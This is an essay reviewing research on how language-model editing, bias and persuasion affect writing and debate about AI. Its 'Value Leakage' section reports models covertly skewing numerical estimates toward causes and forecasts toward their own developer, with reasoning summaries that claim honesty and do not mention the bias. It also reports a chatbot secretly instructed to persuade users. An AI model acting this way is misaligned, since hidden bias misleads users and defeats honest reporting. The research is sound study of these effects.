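Their own measurements suggest that grammar correction is usually fairly safe. When the models saw only the draft and were asked to fix the grammar, they moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 on one of the embedding scales. When they also saw the expert's comments, two of the models moved the essays by 0.033 and 0.042. Those comments often concerned claims, evidence and reasoning, so including them gave the models more than grammar to correct.

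The edits that the paper calls "minimal" were also substantial. They were made with the prompt "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." On a second embedding scale, two models shifted the essays by 0.04 or 0.05 when correcting grammar and by 0.24 to 0.35 when following this prompt. LessWrong's rules exempt light edits but not substantial revision, which is about the right place to draw the line.

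### Hedges, references and meaning

The deleted "perhaps" may be part of a pattern of models making claims sound more certain. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports that Du and colleagues (2026) found models shifting uncertain statements in clinical text towards certainty. Such a shift could turn a doctor's statement that a scan may show a tumour into a statement that it does.

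The evidence from scientific prose points the other way. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* found that models use more adverbial clauses and negations, which suggests more qualified sentences. The two findings are compatible, because a sentence can gain a qualifying clause and still lose the one word that expressed doubt. But they don't justify a general claim that LLMs remove hedges, let alone a claim about how often they do so in essays about AI.

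References may be at greater risk. The same research found that models include fewer references than scientists do, and often remove them when asked to improve a scientist's text. Removing them may make the text read more smoothly, but it also makes the claims harder to check.

Other studies found that LLMs mostly preserve meaning when they rewrite text. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), by Sourati and colleagues, found that LLM rewriting makes writing styles more alike but maintains the meaning. Modzelewski and colleagues had two people check 400 machine-written versions of persuasive texts. Both accepted 88% of them as factually faithful, persuasive and in line with the instructions, and most of the rejected texts contained only minor factual deviations.

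These results conflict with those of Abdulhai and colleagues less than they seem to. A rewritten essay can keep its topic, its position and nearly all its facts but still lose a "perhaps" or reverse one premise. Either change would score as small on most similarity measures, though it could be the most important one in an argument about the chance of human extinction.

### The same change in professional work

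To see whether people who write for their jobs are more careful than volunteers in an experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues studied peer reviews, the reports in which researchers judge one another's papers. The reviews came from ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The conference prohibited reviewers from generating reviews with AI, but Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text came from a language model, classified 21% of the about 75,000 reviews as machine-written.

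The researchers chose about 9,000 papers that each had one review classified as entirely human-written and one classified as entirely machine-written. This comparison is stronger than the one in the essay trial because both reviews were of the same paper. On a scale from 0 to 10, scores averaged 4.43 in the machine-written reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. The study's abstract describes the gap as a full point, but these averages differ by only 0.3.

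The two kinds of review also differed in what they commented on, again as sorted by an LLM. Human reviewers were 32% more likely to praise a paper's clarity and 58% more likely to criticise it. Machine-written reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work and 84% more likely to comment on whether a method would work at a larger scale.

Some of this difference may come from the reviewers rather than the models. Reviewers who break the rules by having a model write their review may have read the paper less closely, or be more lenient, than those who write unaided. Pangram can also misclassify reviews. Still, the changes in emphasis are large, and they occurred where reviewers had reputations to protect.

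### What readers can no longer tell apart

Chen and Chen tested how much a message still reveals about its writer after a language model polishes it. They took 33,841 short English texts that people had already rated for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and distress. Four small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, rewrote texts from this set. The main instruction was "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning."

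Llama 3.1, which edited most heavily of the four models, polished a pair of comments, one mildly dismissive and one openly hostile. In one of them, "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". Human raters had scored the original comments 0.17 and 0.89 for toxicity, and a program trained to estimate toxicity gave them 0.33 and 0.93. After the edits, the program gave them 0.04 and 0.01, so the hostile comment now scored as the less toxic of the two.

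Chen and Chen compare this to audio compression, which makes the loud parts of a recording quieter. To measure the loss, they checked how well the program's estimates agreed with the human ratings before and after polishing:

retention = agreement on polished text / agreement on original text

Polishing by Llama reduced the correlation for toxicity from 0.830 to 0.345, or 42% of its original value. The correlation for politeness fell to 67% of its original value. Polishing almost fully preserved a message's topic, its irony, and whether it was positive or negative. Across all the models and instructions, messages lost about 10 percentage points of the information on toxicity and 8 of the information on politeness for each additional 10% of words changed.

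The loss comes from polishing, not from paraphrase in general. Translating the messages into German and back changed 21% of the words but kept 92% of the information about toxicity. The polishing models deleted the features that mark a message as hostile. Llama removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it, repeated punctuation from 84%, and intensifiers such as "absolutely" from 65%.

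A reader who knows that people polish their messages might learn to allow for it. Whether this can work depends on the kind of loss. If polishing made every message seem two points milder, readers could simply add the two points back. But if a mild message and a furious one turn into nearly the same sentence, no adjustment can separate them. To see how much was recoverable, Chen and Chen retrained the program on polished messages. Its correlation with the human toxicity ratings rose from 0.345 to 0.533, still well short of the original 0.830:

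(0.533 − 0.345) / (0.830 − 0.345) = 0.39

Retraining recovered 39% of what polishing had removed. For politeness, it recovered 54%. Telling an LLM that a message was polished and asking it to judge what the original writer felt recovered only 6% of the loss for toxicity.

Heavier editing removed much more of the information on toxicity. Qwen3-14B changed 10% of the words and kept 94% of that information. Both it and Llama kept at least 98% when instructed to fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation. When instructed to sound more professional, Llama changed 63% of the words and kept 28% of the information.

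All the readers in these tests were programs, and people may pick up cues that programs miss. The messages were also much shorter than an essay, and the programs judged toxicity, while most readers of an article about AI want to judge how careful the writer is. But the same mechanism could easily hide differences in care. Suppose one person writes "AGI by 2027, absolutely GUARANTEED!!!" and another writes that 2027 seems a bit more likely than not. If a model turns both into a calm statement that AGI is likely by 2027, readers lose a good reason to trust the second writer more.

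Models can hide persuasion in a similar way. When Modzelewski and colleagues asked models to rewrite persuasive passages more subtly without changing the content, LLMs became much worse at recognising the persuasion, with scores on a standard accuracy measure falling by 20% on average.

### What models say about AI

The effects described so far do not depend on the subject of the text. But people also ask models about AI itself, and the answers can end up in essays, so any bias in those answers could directly affect the debate about AI.

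Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for ranked lists of the five best investments, fields of study, careers and startup ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists. When it appeared, its average rank was 1.23, so it usually came first. There are no correct lists to compare these with, and AI may have been a good recommendation. Every prompt also asked what was best or most promising at the time, and that wording favours fashionable answers.

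Their second test is more informative because it compares the models' estimates with recorded salaries. They used US Labor Department records to match 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs by occupation, state, industry and wage level, then asked the models to estimate the salaries. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others.

The AI jobs might have differed from the others in some way that the matching missed. So the researchers also took 495 matched pairs and swapped only the job titles, leaving every other detail in the prompt the same. An AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2%. In the real records, the AI jobs in these pairs paid 2.7% more, so the models exaggerated the premium:

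1.102 / 1.027 ≈ 1.07

All 11 models overestimated salaries more for AI jobs than for the other jobs. They also overestimated the number of degrees awarded by AI programmes, by 28% more than for similar computing programmes.

This is good evidence that models overrate AI as a field to work or study in. The implications for timelines and risk are less clear. A model that exaggerates AI's prospects might predict AGI too early. It might also understate the dangers because it associates AI with good things, or overstate them because it overestimates what AI will be able to do. Trabelsi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which LLMs expressed more positive attitudes towards AGI than people did, but a positive attitude towards AGI does not imply a particular forecast about it.

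Models can also favour a particular company, and one line of hidden text can change which one. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had models match good and bad words with the names of AI systems. In ChatGPT's public interface, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini 98% of the time. Through the interface for programmers, without instructions identifying the model, the figure was 53%, no different from chance. Adding a line identifying it as ChatGPT restored the preference. When the line identified it as Gemini instead, GPT-4o favoured GPT only 0.2% of the time. Matching words is very different from writing an essay, but readers of machine-written text almost never see the instructions behind it.

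In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for such preferences in answers to practical questions. They call it "value leakage" when a model's values affect its answer against the user's wishes, and describe the leakage as covert if neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning discloses it. By "values" they mean consistent preferences inferred from what a model says and does.

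In the paper's most artificial test, models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. An unbiased model should land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. In one case, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate downwards until it reached 36 million. Along the way, the summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

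In another test, models were given a post in which Gary Marcus, a critic of LLMs, said that LLMs will not lead to AGI. They were then asked for the probability that any company would reach AGI through LLMs by 2035. In some versions the post ended by tagging an AI company, which should make no difference to the answer. In a similar test, the user mentioned a possible investment in one of the companies, then asked for the chance that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years. Each model gave 21,000 answers to each question. The table shows how the average probability changed, in percentage points, when the prompt named the model's own developer instead of another company.

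| Model | AGI through LLMs by 2035 | AI bubble bursts within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | slightly higher | −2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +3.2 | −6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | similar to Opus 4.7 | −3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | no change | no change |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −3.9 | +1.2 |

The Claude models gave forecasts more favourable to AI companies when the prompt named Anthropic, Gemini gave less favourable ones when the prompt named Google, and the GPT models' forecasts did not change when the prompt named OpenAI. These results do not show that machine-written text about AI shifts in a single direction. Gemini's shift on AGI came mainly from one of the three wordings of the question. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results do not rank developers fairly.

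The shifts are small. Going from 20% to 23.2% multiplies the odds by about 1.2, while going from 20%, the top of Erdil's range for a rapid intelligence explosion, to Kokotajlo's 50% multiplies them by four. The table shows only how much a model's answer depends on an irrelevant name, so it can't show whether the answers to every version of the question are too high or too low.

Users would rarely notice the influence. On the AGI question, the models' reasoning and answers mostly didn't mention any possible bias. On the bubble question, the Claude models' output often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely mentioned its effect on the number.

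A bias in the choice of evidence would be even harder to spot. In another of these tests, a user with an interesting job was considering a better-paid but duller one, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. "Crafting a Job" argues that employees can reshape their work to make it more meaningful, which is a reason not to worry about a dull job. Claude Fable 5 cited this paper in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also leaned more towards accepting the offer when it came from Anthropic. A model that chose sources this way for an essay on AI risk could mislead readers without stating anything false, and checking each citation would not reveal what the model had left out.

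## Field data on polish as a sign of quality

Dense, professional prose used to be fairly good evidence that its writer was an expert. Records from hiring and scientific publishing show how far LLMs have weakened that evidence, and whether readers noticed.

### Why good prose used to be informative

The economist Michael Spence set out the reasoning, which economists call costly signalling, in 1973, using education as the main example. An employer can't see how able applicants are, but can see who has a degree. Able people find a degree easier to get, so more of them get one. Employers are then right to prefer graduates, even if the course taught nothing useful. This works only if less able people need more effort to get a degree. If anyone could get one without effort, employers could learn nothing about ability from it.

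Prose can work in the same way. People who understand a subject find it easier to write well about it, and people who care whether their argument is right tend to spend longer on it. Readers who can't check the argument can therefore learn something about its quality from how well it is written. Unlike ease of reading as a cue to truth, this cue depends on the writer's effort, so even a difficult text can provide it.

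Suppose that 80% of strong arguments and 30% of weak ones were polished before LLMs, and that LLMs raise these shares to 95% and 90%. These shares are invented to illustrate how polish becomes a weaker sign of quality. The last two rows show how confident a reader who starts at 50% should be that an argument is strong after seeing whether it is polished.

| | Before LLMs | After LLMs |
|---|---|---|
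| Strong arguments that are polished | 80% | 95% |
| Weak arguments that are polished | 30% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of polish | 2.7 | 1.06 |
| Warranted confidence if the text is polished | 73% | 51% |
| Warranted confidence if the text is rough | 22% | 33% |

A reader who trusts polish as much as before gives a polished text a 73% chance of being good, when only 51% is warranted, and a rough text 22%, when 33% is warranted. So someone who writes up a good argument clumsily, without a model, gets too little credit.

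AI doesn't have to make polish a weaker sign of quality. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models a pitch whose quality depends on the writer's effort, expertise, luck and any boost from AI. If AI helps experts and novices about equally, their pitches become harder to tell apart. If it helps experts far more, the pitches become more informative. In the invented example, if AI polished only strong arguments, so that 95% of strong arguments and 30% of weak ones would read as polished, the likelihood ratio would rise to 3.2.

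Cowgill and colleagues had 343 people write job applications or startup pitches, both in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none. The participants wrote each pitch first without ChatGPT and then with permission to use it. Another 801 people, with experience of hiring or investing, judged whether the writers had really worked in the field. These evaluators made 4 to 9% more errors when the writers had access to ChatGPT. They were also 6 to 9% more interested in a costlier check, such as a background investigation. The evaluators knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with, so hidden use can't explain the errors.

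Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than novices, and evaluators became more accurate. A model may therefore make the debate about AI more informative when it helps knowledgeable people write in a language they don't know well.

### Job applications

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short online jobs. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and 2.7 million applications, each with a price and a short written proposal. They had an LLM score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the applicant clearly read the job description and responded to it. The site's click records showed how long most applicants spent reading and writing.

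Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, applicants spent about a minute and a half on each proposal on average. Proposals that took longer were better tailored, even when comparing proposals by the same applicant. Tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better raised the chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to favor better-tailored proposals, because the applicants who sent them were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, partly because they had put in more effort.

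In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes proposals. Galdin and Silbert looked again at jobs posted after late March 2024, when employers had had almost a year to get used to it. Proposals from the tool scored 11.9 for tailoring on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and applicants who spent longer on them got lower scores. Effort still predicted better tailoring when applicants didn't use the tool, but less strongly among proposals by the same person. The value employers placed on tailoring fell by 42%, to $14.85, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person they hired would do the job well.

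So employers had adapted, but perhaps not enough. If tailoring no longer predicts the quality of the work, it is worth nothing, yet employers still acted as if it were worth almost $15. This comes closest in the field data to showing a reader who keeps part of an old habit. The evidence is incomplete because Galdin and Silbert could see results only for people whom employers hired. An employer who hires someone with a poor proposal usually has another reason to trust them, which makes proposals look less informative than they are.

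Employers paid for tailoring. Even before LLMs, they showed no clear willingness to pay for the more general qualities that the LLM also scored, including clear English and a professional tone. In an essay about AI risk, the equivalent of tailoring might be a specific reply to the best objection, which readers could take as proof that the writer had thought hard about the subject. Models can produce both that kind of reply and tidy sentences.

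Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used 5.8 million applications on the same site to compare employers' responses before the tool's launch with those in the five months after it. They measured tailoring by the overlap in keywords between the letter and the job post. The link between tailoring and callbacks, in which an employer contacts an applicant, fell by 52%, and the drop began within a month.

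Employers couldn't see who had used the tool. The link between tailoring a letter and being rewarded for it fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Some of the rest may have been written with ChatGPT, but people who tailored their own letters probably lost part of their reward too.

### Scientific manuscripts

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review. They used a detector to identify abstracts that showed signs of an LLM, and measured the writing's complexity by sentence and word length. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether papers posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

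More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024 showed the same reversal. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language often disguises weak research.

Their data don't establish that, because they compare two groups of papers from the same period, and scientists chose for themselves whether to use a model. Those with weak results may have relied on it most and ended up with the densest prose. Or reviewers may have rejected good work because they disliked prose that looked machine-written. Publication reflects reviewers' opinions of a paper, so it can't separate these explanations. Either way, complex prose didn't get LLM users better treatment from reviewers, which is evidence against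 the simple fear that polish fools expert readers.

Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, tested whether reviewers of ICLR papers changed what they rewarded between 2018 and 2025. The papers also changed over those years, which makes this hard to measure, so Zheng compared 124,615 human reviews with machine reviews of papers from the same years. One family of models produced all the machine reviews in early 2025 from a single prompt, so any change across years in those reviews had to come from the papers.

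Between 2018 and 2020, human reviewers gave slightly higher scores to papers whose abstracts used many long, non-technical words. Papers with abstracts at the 90th percentile for such words scored 0.075 standard deviations higher than those with typical abstracts. Between 2023 and 2025, the difference was 0.002. In machine reviews, it was similar in both periods, at 0.109 and 0.094. Human reviewers thus stopped rewarding a style that had become easy to produce.

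A change in taste could also explain the result, because the human reward was already close to zero for the 2023 conference, whose authors had submitted their papers before ChatGPT existed. Zheng accepts that such a change would look the same in the data, and that the study can't show whether the new scores are more accurate.

Models that judge text may also treat polish as a sign of quality. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, compared ChatGPT's ratings of 99,277 articles with scores from Britain's national research assessment. In many subjects, long and complex abstracts were more closely associated with high ratings from ChatGPT than with high scores from the experts. A chatbot asked to judge an essay about AI timelines may therefore rate it more highly for elaborate prose.

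Resisting machine-written prose takes effort. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined 6,957 submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal they help to edit. Submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, and heavily machine-written papers accounted for nearly all of the increase. Abstracts also became much harder to read. The editors rejected almost all the heavily machine-written papers, though a leading journal rejects most papers anyway. They also write that "the humans are getting tired". Few readers of online essays will put in as much effort as an editor.

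Rejecting everything that looks machine-written would also be a mistake. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) analysed 69,209 health informatics articles and concluded that LLM help is "not simply a marker of lower-quality" scholarship. The sample included only published articles, so editors had already rejected the worst submissions.

### The return to reputation

When readers stop trusting the writing, they may turn to reputation instead, as Cui and colleagues found with employers on Freelancer.com. After the tool's launch, the link between callbacks and an applicant's reputation score, which the site calculates from past reviews, became 22% stronger. The link between that score and final job offers didn't change significantly. Kusumegi and colleagues expect that scientific editors and reviewers may similarly rely more on an author's pedigree and institution, but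 they didn't measure this.

Reputation may be a poor substitute for written proposals as a sign of ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other traits employers can see explain only about 3% of the differences in applicants' ability. They also simulated a market in which employers could not judge ability from written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired people in the top fifth for ability 19% less often, and people in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

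Cui and colleagues, however, saw no change in how many jobs led to a hire, how many jobs workers completed, or what the jobs paid. They think reputation partly replaced the weakened signal. Their findings conflict with the simulation less than they appear to, because the simulation removes the signal completely, while in the real market it only weakened. Even in the simulation, the share of jobs that led to a hire fell by only 1.5%, and employers were about as well off because they paid lower wages to less able workers. The totals can therefore stay steady even if different people get the work.

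Newcomers with ability but no record lose the most. In the debate about AI, that might be an unknown researcher with a careful argument that AGI is further off than most people think. Good writing could once have persuaded people to consider that argument. If readers now judge by who wrote something, they will hear more from company founders and famous scientists.

A freelancer's reputation at least comes from clients who paid for similar work. An AI researcher may be famous for building systems, which is a different skill from forecasting their effects. Some of the best-known forecasters also run companies with a stake in the answer. Relying on prominent researchers doesn't settle much either, because they disagree so widely about p(doom) that a reader can find a respected name for nearly any view.

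### Why readers of essays get weaker feedback

An employer misled by a well-written proposal often finds out within days, when the code doesn't work, and has wasted time and perhaps money. Readers can rarely check claims about AGI or extinction so soon, and they usually lose nothing in the meantime by believing a weak argument. Even if humanity survives, that wouldn't show whether the risk of extinction had been 10% or 1%, because survival is likely either way. Without results to compare with their first impressions, readers can't learn how reliable a sign of quality polish now is. Researchers can provide this feedback by using questions with known answers, but readers of ordinary essays don't get it.

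Feedback can't fully explain why employers adapted, though. Few employers on Freelancer.com hire often enough to learn from their own mistakes, and callbacks changed within a month. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers had heard about generative AI or noticed how many well-written letters they were getting. The average job attracted about 51 applications, so an employer could see the change by reading through them. Experience still helped, as employers who had hired before the launch cut the weight they gave to tailoring by 51%, compared with 28.5% for those who hadn't.

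People who read about AI have also heard of ChatGPT, so they too may become suspicious of polished prose without ever learning which arguments were right. But they usually read one essay at a time, not fifty answers to the same question. Without feedback, readers who ignore polish and readers who treat it as a sign of a bad argument can both go years without learning which approach is more accurate.

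## Experiments in which language models try to persuade

Persuasion experiments measure how far a text changes people's minds. Hiring records and peer reviews don't measure this, though they do show whether readers still reward polish. In most persuasion experiments, researchers tell a model to argue for one side of a question, so the effects are probably larger than those of ordinary editing, such as tidying up an essay.

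### What a shift of a few points means

Participants first rate how much they agree with a statement, such as a proposed policy, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read a message or talk with a chatbot and rate the statement again. A control group reads or chats about something unrelated, because people rarely give the same answer twice. If average agreement rises from 50 to 60 among people who read the message and from 50 to 51 in the control group, the message raised agreement by 9 points.

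An average effect of 9 points could mean that everyone moved by 9 points, or that a few people changed their minds completely and most didn't move. It also doesn't show how many people changed sides. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) reported one result both as an average shift and as a change in a vote. A single conversation with a chatbot about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, moved average agreement by 0.49 on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers treated a question about paying $1,500 a month as a vote, the same conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points.

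Supporting a policy is also different from being confident that a claim is true. Someone whose support for a carbon tax rises from 50 to 60 may have learned a fact or come to care more about the climate. These experiments therefore measure how much people's views changed without showing how much they should have changed. The next section covers experiments with a known right answer, which come closer to showing this.

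### Single messages and conversations

The early experiments mostly used single messages. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai and colleagues had GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 write short arguments about policies. These moved opinion by 2 to 4 points, about as much as arguments by lay people.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 comparisons between models and people from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Their search for studies ended in May 2025. They found no overall advantage for either side, with an average difference of *g* = 0.02 and a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09, but the individual results varied much more than chance would explain. Seven of the 12 comparisons used single messages, and the model in five of those was GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. An exploratory analysis suggested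 that models do better against people in conversations than in single messages, but this is weak evidence because the analysis estimated five effects from only 12 results.

A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, compared written messages with conversations. It included three experiments run in 2025 with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved people 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved people 3.6 points more. Most arguments about AI timelines reach people as essays or posts, so the message figures are more relevant here, although an essay is usually much longer than 200 words.

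Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, though the researchers believed they were the same size. What developers do to a model after its initial training can therefore matter more than scale. Giving a model personal information about its listener added less than half a point, which is evidence against the fear that models persuade mainly by tailoring arguments to each person.

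### Debate champions and canvassers

Lay people are a weak standard of comparison, because the people who write influential essays about AI are usually practised at it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited much stronger opponents. They held a persuasion tournament for lay people and took roughly the top tenth. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research on them. The researchers instructed the models to argue with facts and evidence, which had worked best in the 2025 study. All the conversations were in writing.

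| Persuader | Effect in points | The models' lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best lay people from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the model and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching didn't make them significantly more persuasive. Among participants who initially opposed the side they heard, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders.

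In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years.

Speed and length explain much of the models' lead. A model's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the models write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. So the models' phrasing gave them no advantage over skilled human writing at similar length and speed. But elite debaters already write well, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of polish when a model replaces bad prose.

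### How long the effects last, and how often they arise

Much of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect on a new decision about donating.

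If the effects of arguments about AI fade at a similar rate, someone who reads one persuasive essay on AI risk and then forgets the subject may return almost to their original view within a year. But people who follow the debate will keep meeting the same arguments, and repetition alone can strengthen belief. None of these follow-ups tested the effect of repeatedly hearing one side.

Velez and colleagues came closer to that situation with a chatbot that 3,160 people used in place of their usual one. After a four-week settling-in period, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on a basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely distinguishable from zero. On the question about $1,500 a month, the shift was 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant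 on its own. Some of the other participants had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the eight weeks of secret arguments.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the people it was trying to persuade, and 40% of them never saw a mention. But rarity can't be the whole explanation. Velez and colleagues estimated that people who received an argument moved by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those whose topics gave it few, but were no more persuaded. The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words per covert conversation in sentences that named a basic income, compared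 with 212 in the open one.

The tenfold difference is partly due to timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended, while participants might have seen the covert arguments weeks before their effect was measured. If the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 study, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, which is still four times the covert effect.

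These results make some routes to distortion look less likely than others. A slightly biased forecast about AI in a model's answer on another subject resembles the covert condition and probably changes few minds. Reading an essay on why AGI is near is more like the open conversation, because the reader has chosen the subject and pays attention to it for several minutes.

### What does the persuading

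To find out what makes models persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed some models in the 2025 study to tell stories, some to appeal to the listener's moral values, and some to supply facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction.

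The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in about 91,000 conversations. They call this count "information density", although it isn't adjusted for the length of the conversation. Instructions that led the models to make more claims also made them more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the model versions they tested, and for 75% among models fully trained by their developers.

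Hackenburg and colleagues reported the same pattern in 2026, for people as well as models. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words when both were analysed together, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned instructions and speed limits, and each can change much about a conversation besides the number of claims. Two results from the 2026 study are also hard to explain if only the number of claims matters. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims, or about 4.6 per conversation, yet their persuasiveness hardly rose. The slowed-down models made about 12 claims per conversation but only tied with those debaters.

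#### More claims, more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An automated fact-checker, which they had tested against professionals, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence and 78% under other instructions. That version was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

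The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training. The effect would be 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. The combined system made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average system made 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. From these figures:

average system: 5.6 × 0.84 ≈ 4.7 accurate claims, 5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9 inaccurate

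most persuasive system: 22.5 × 0.70 ≈ 15.8 accurate claims, 22.5 × 0.30 ≈ 6.8 inaccurate

People who talked with the most persuasive system heard more than three times as many true claims as usual and more than seven times as many false ones, so they could learn more facts and also pick up more false beliefs.

The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims, not the source of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. The trade-off is also not inevitable. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

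#### Evidence, or the appearance of evidence

Tom Stafford, a cognitive scientist, takes the hopeful view that models persuade because people respond to evidence and argument. The results of the different instructions support this. A model told to tell a story writes about as fluently as one told to cite statistics, but the statistics moved people further. If fluency were the main reason people were persuaded, the choice of strategy should have mattered less. On this view, a machine-written essay on AI risk changes readers' minds mainly by giving them reasons, as an essay should.

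A dense list of claims can work as a surface cue. Readers who can't check any of the claims can still see that there are many, and take that as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't separate this explanation from two others: each claim might persuade readers a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that suits a particular reader.

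Participants in the 2026 study showed little ability to tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as true claims did, and just as strongly with the feeling of having learned a lot. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

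It can be reasonable to believe claims one can't check if about four in five are true. The greater danger is that a model told to argue for one side will leave out true facts that favour the other. Suppose a model can find 25 true facts suggesting that AGI is near, but could just as easily have found 25 suggesting that it is far off. The length of its list is then not evidence for either view (its likelihood ratio is 1). Some of the individual facts may still be good evidence, but a reader has to weigh each one and ask what is missing. Someone who treats the 25 facts as a fair sample of all the evidence will become too confident that AGI is near.

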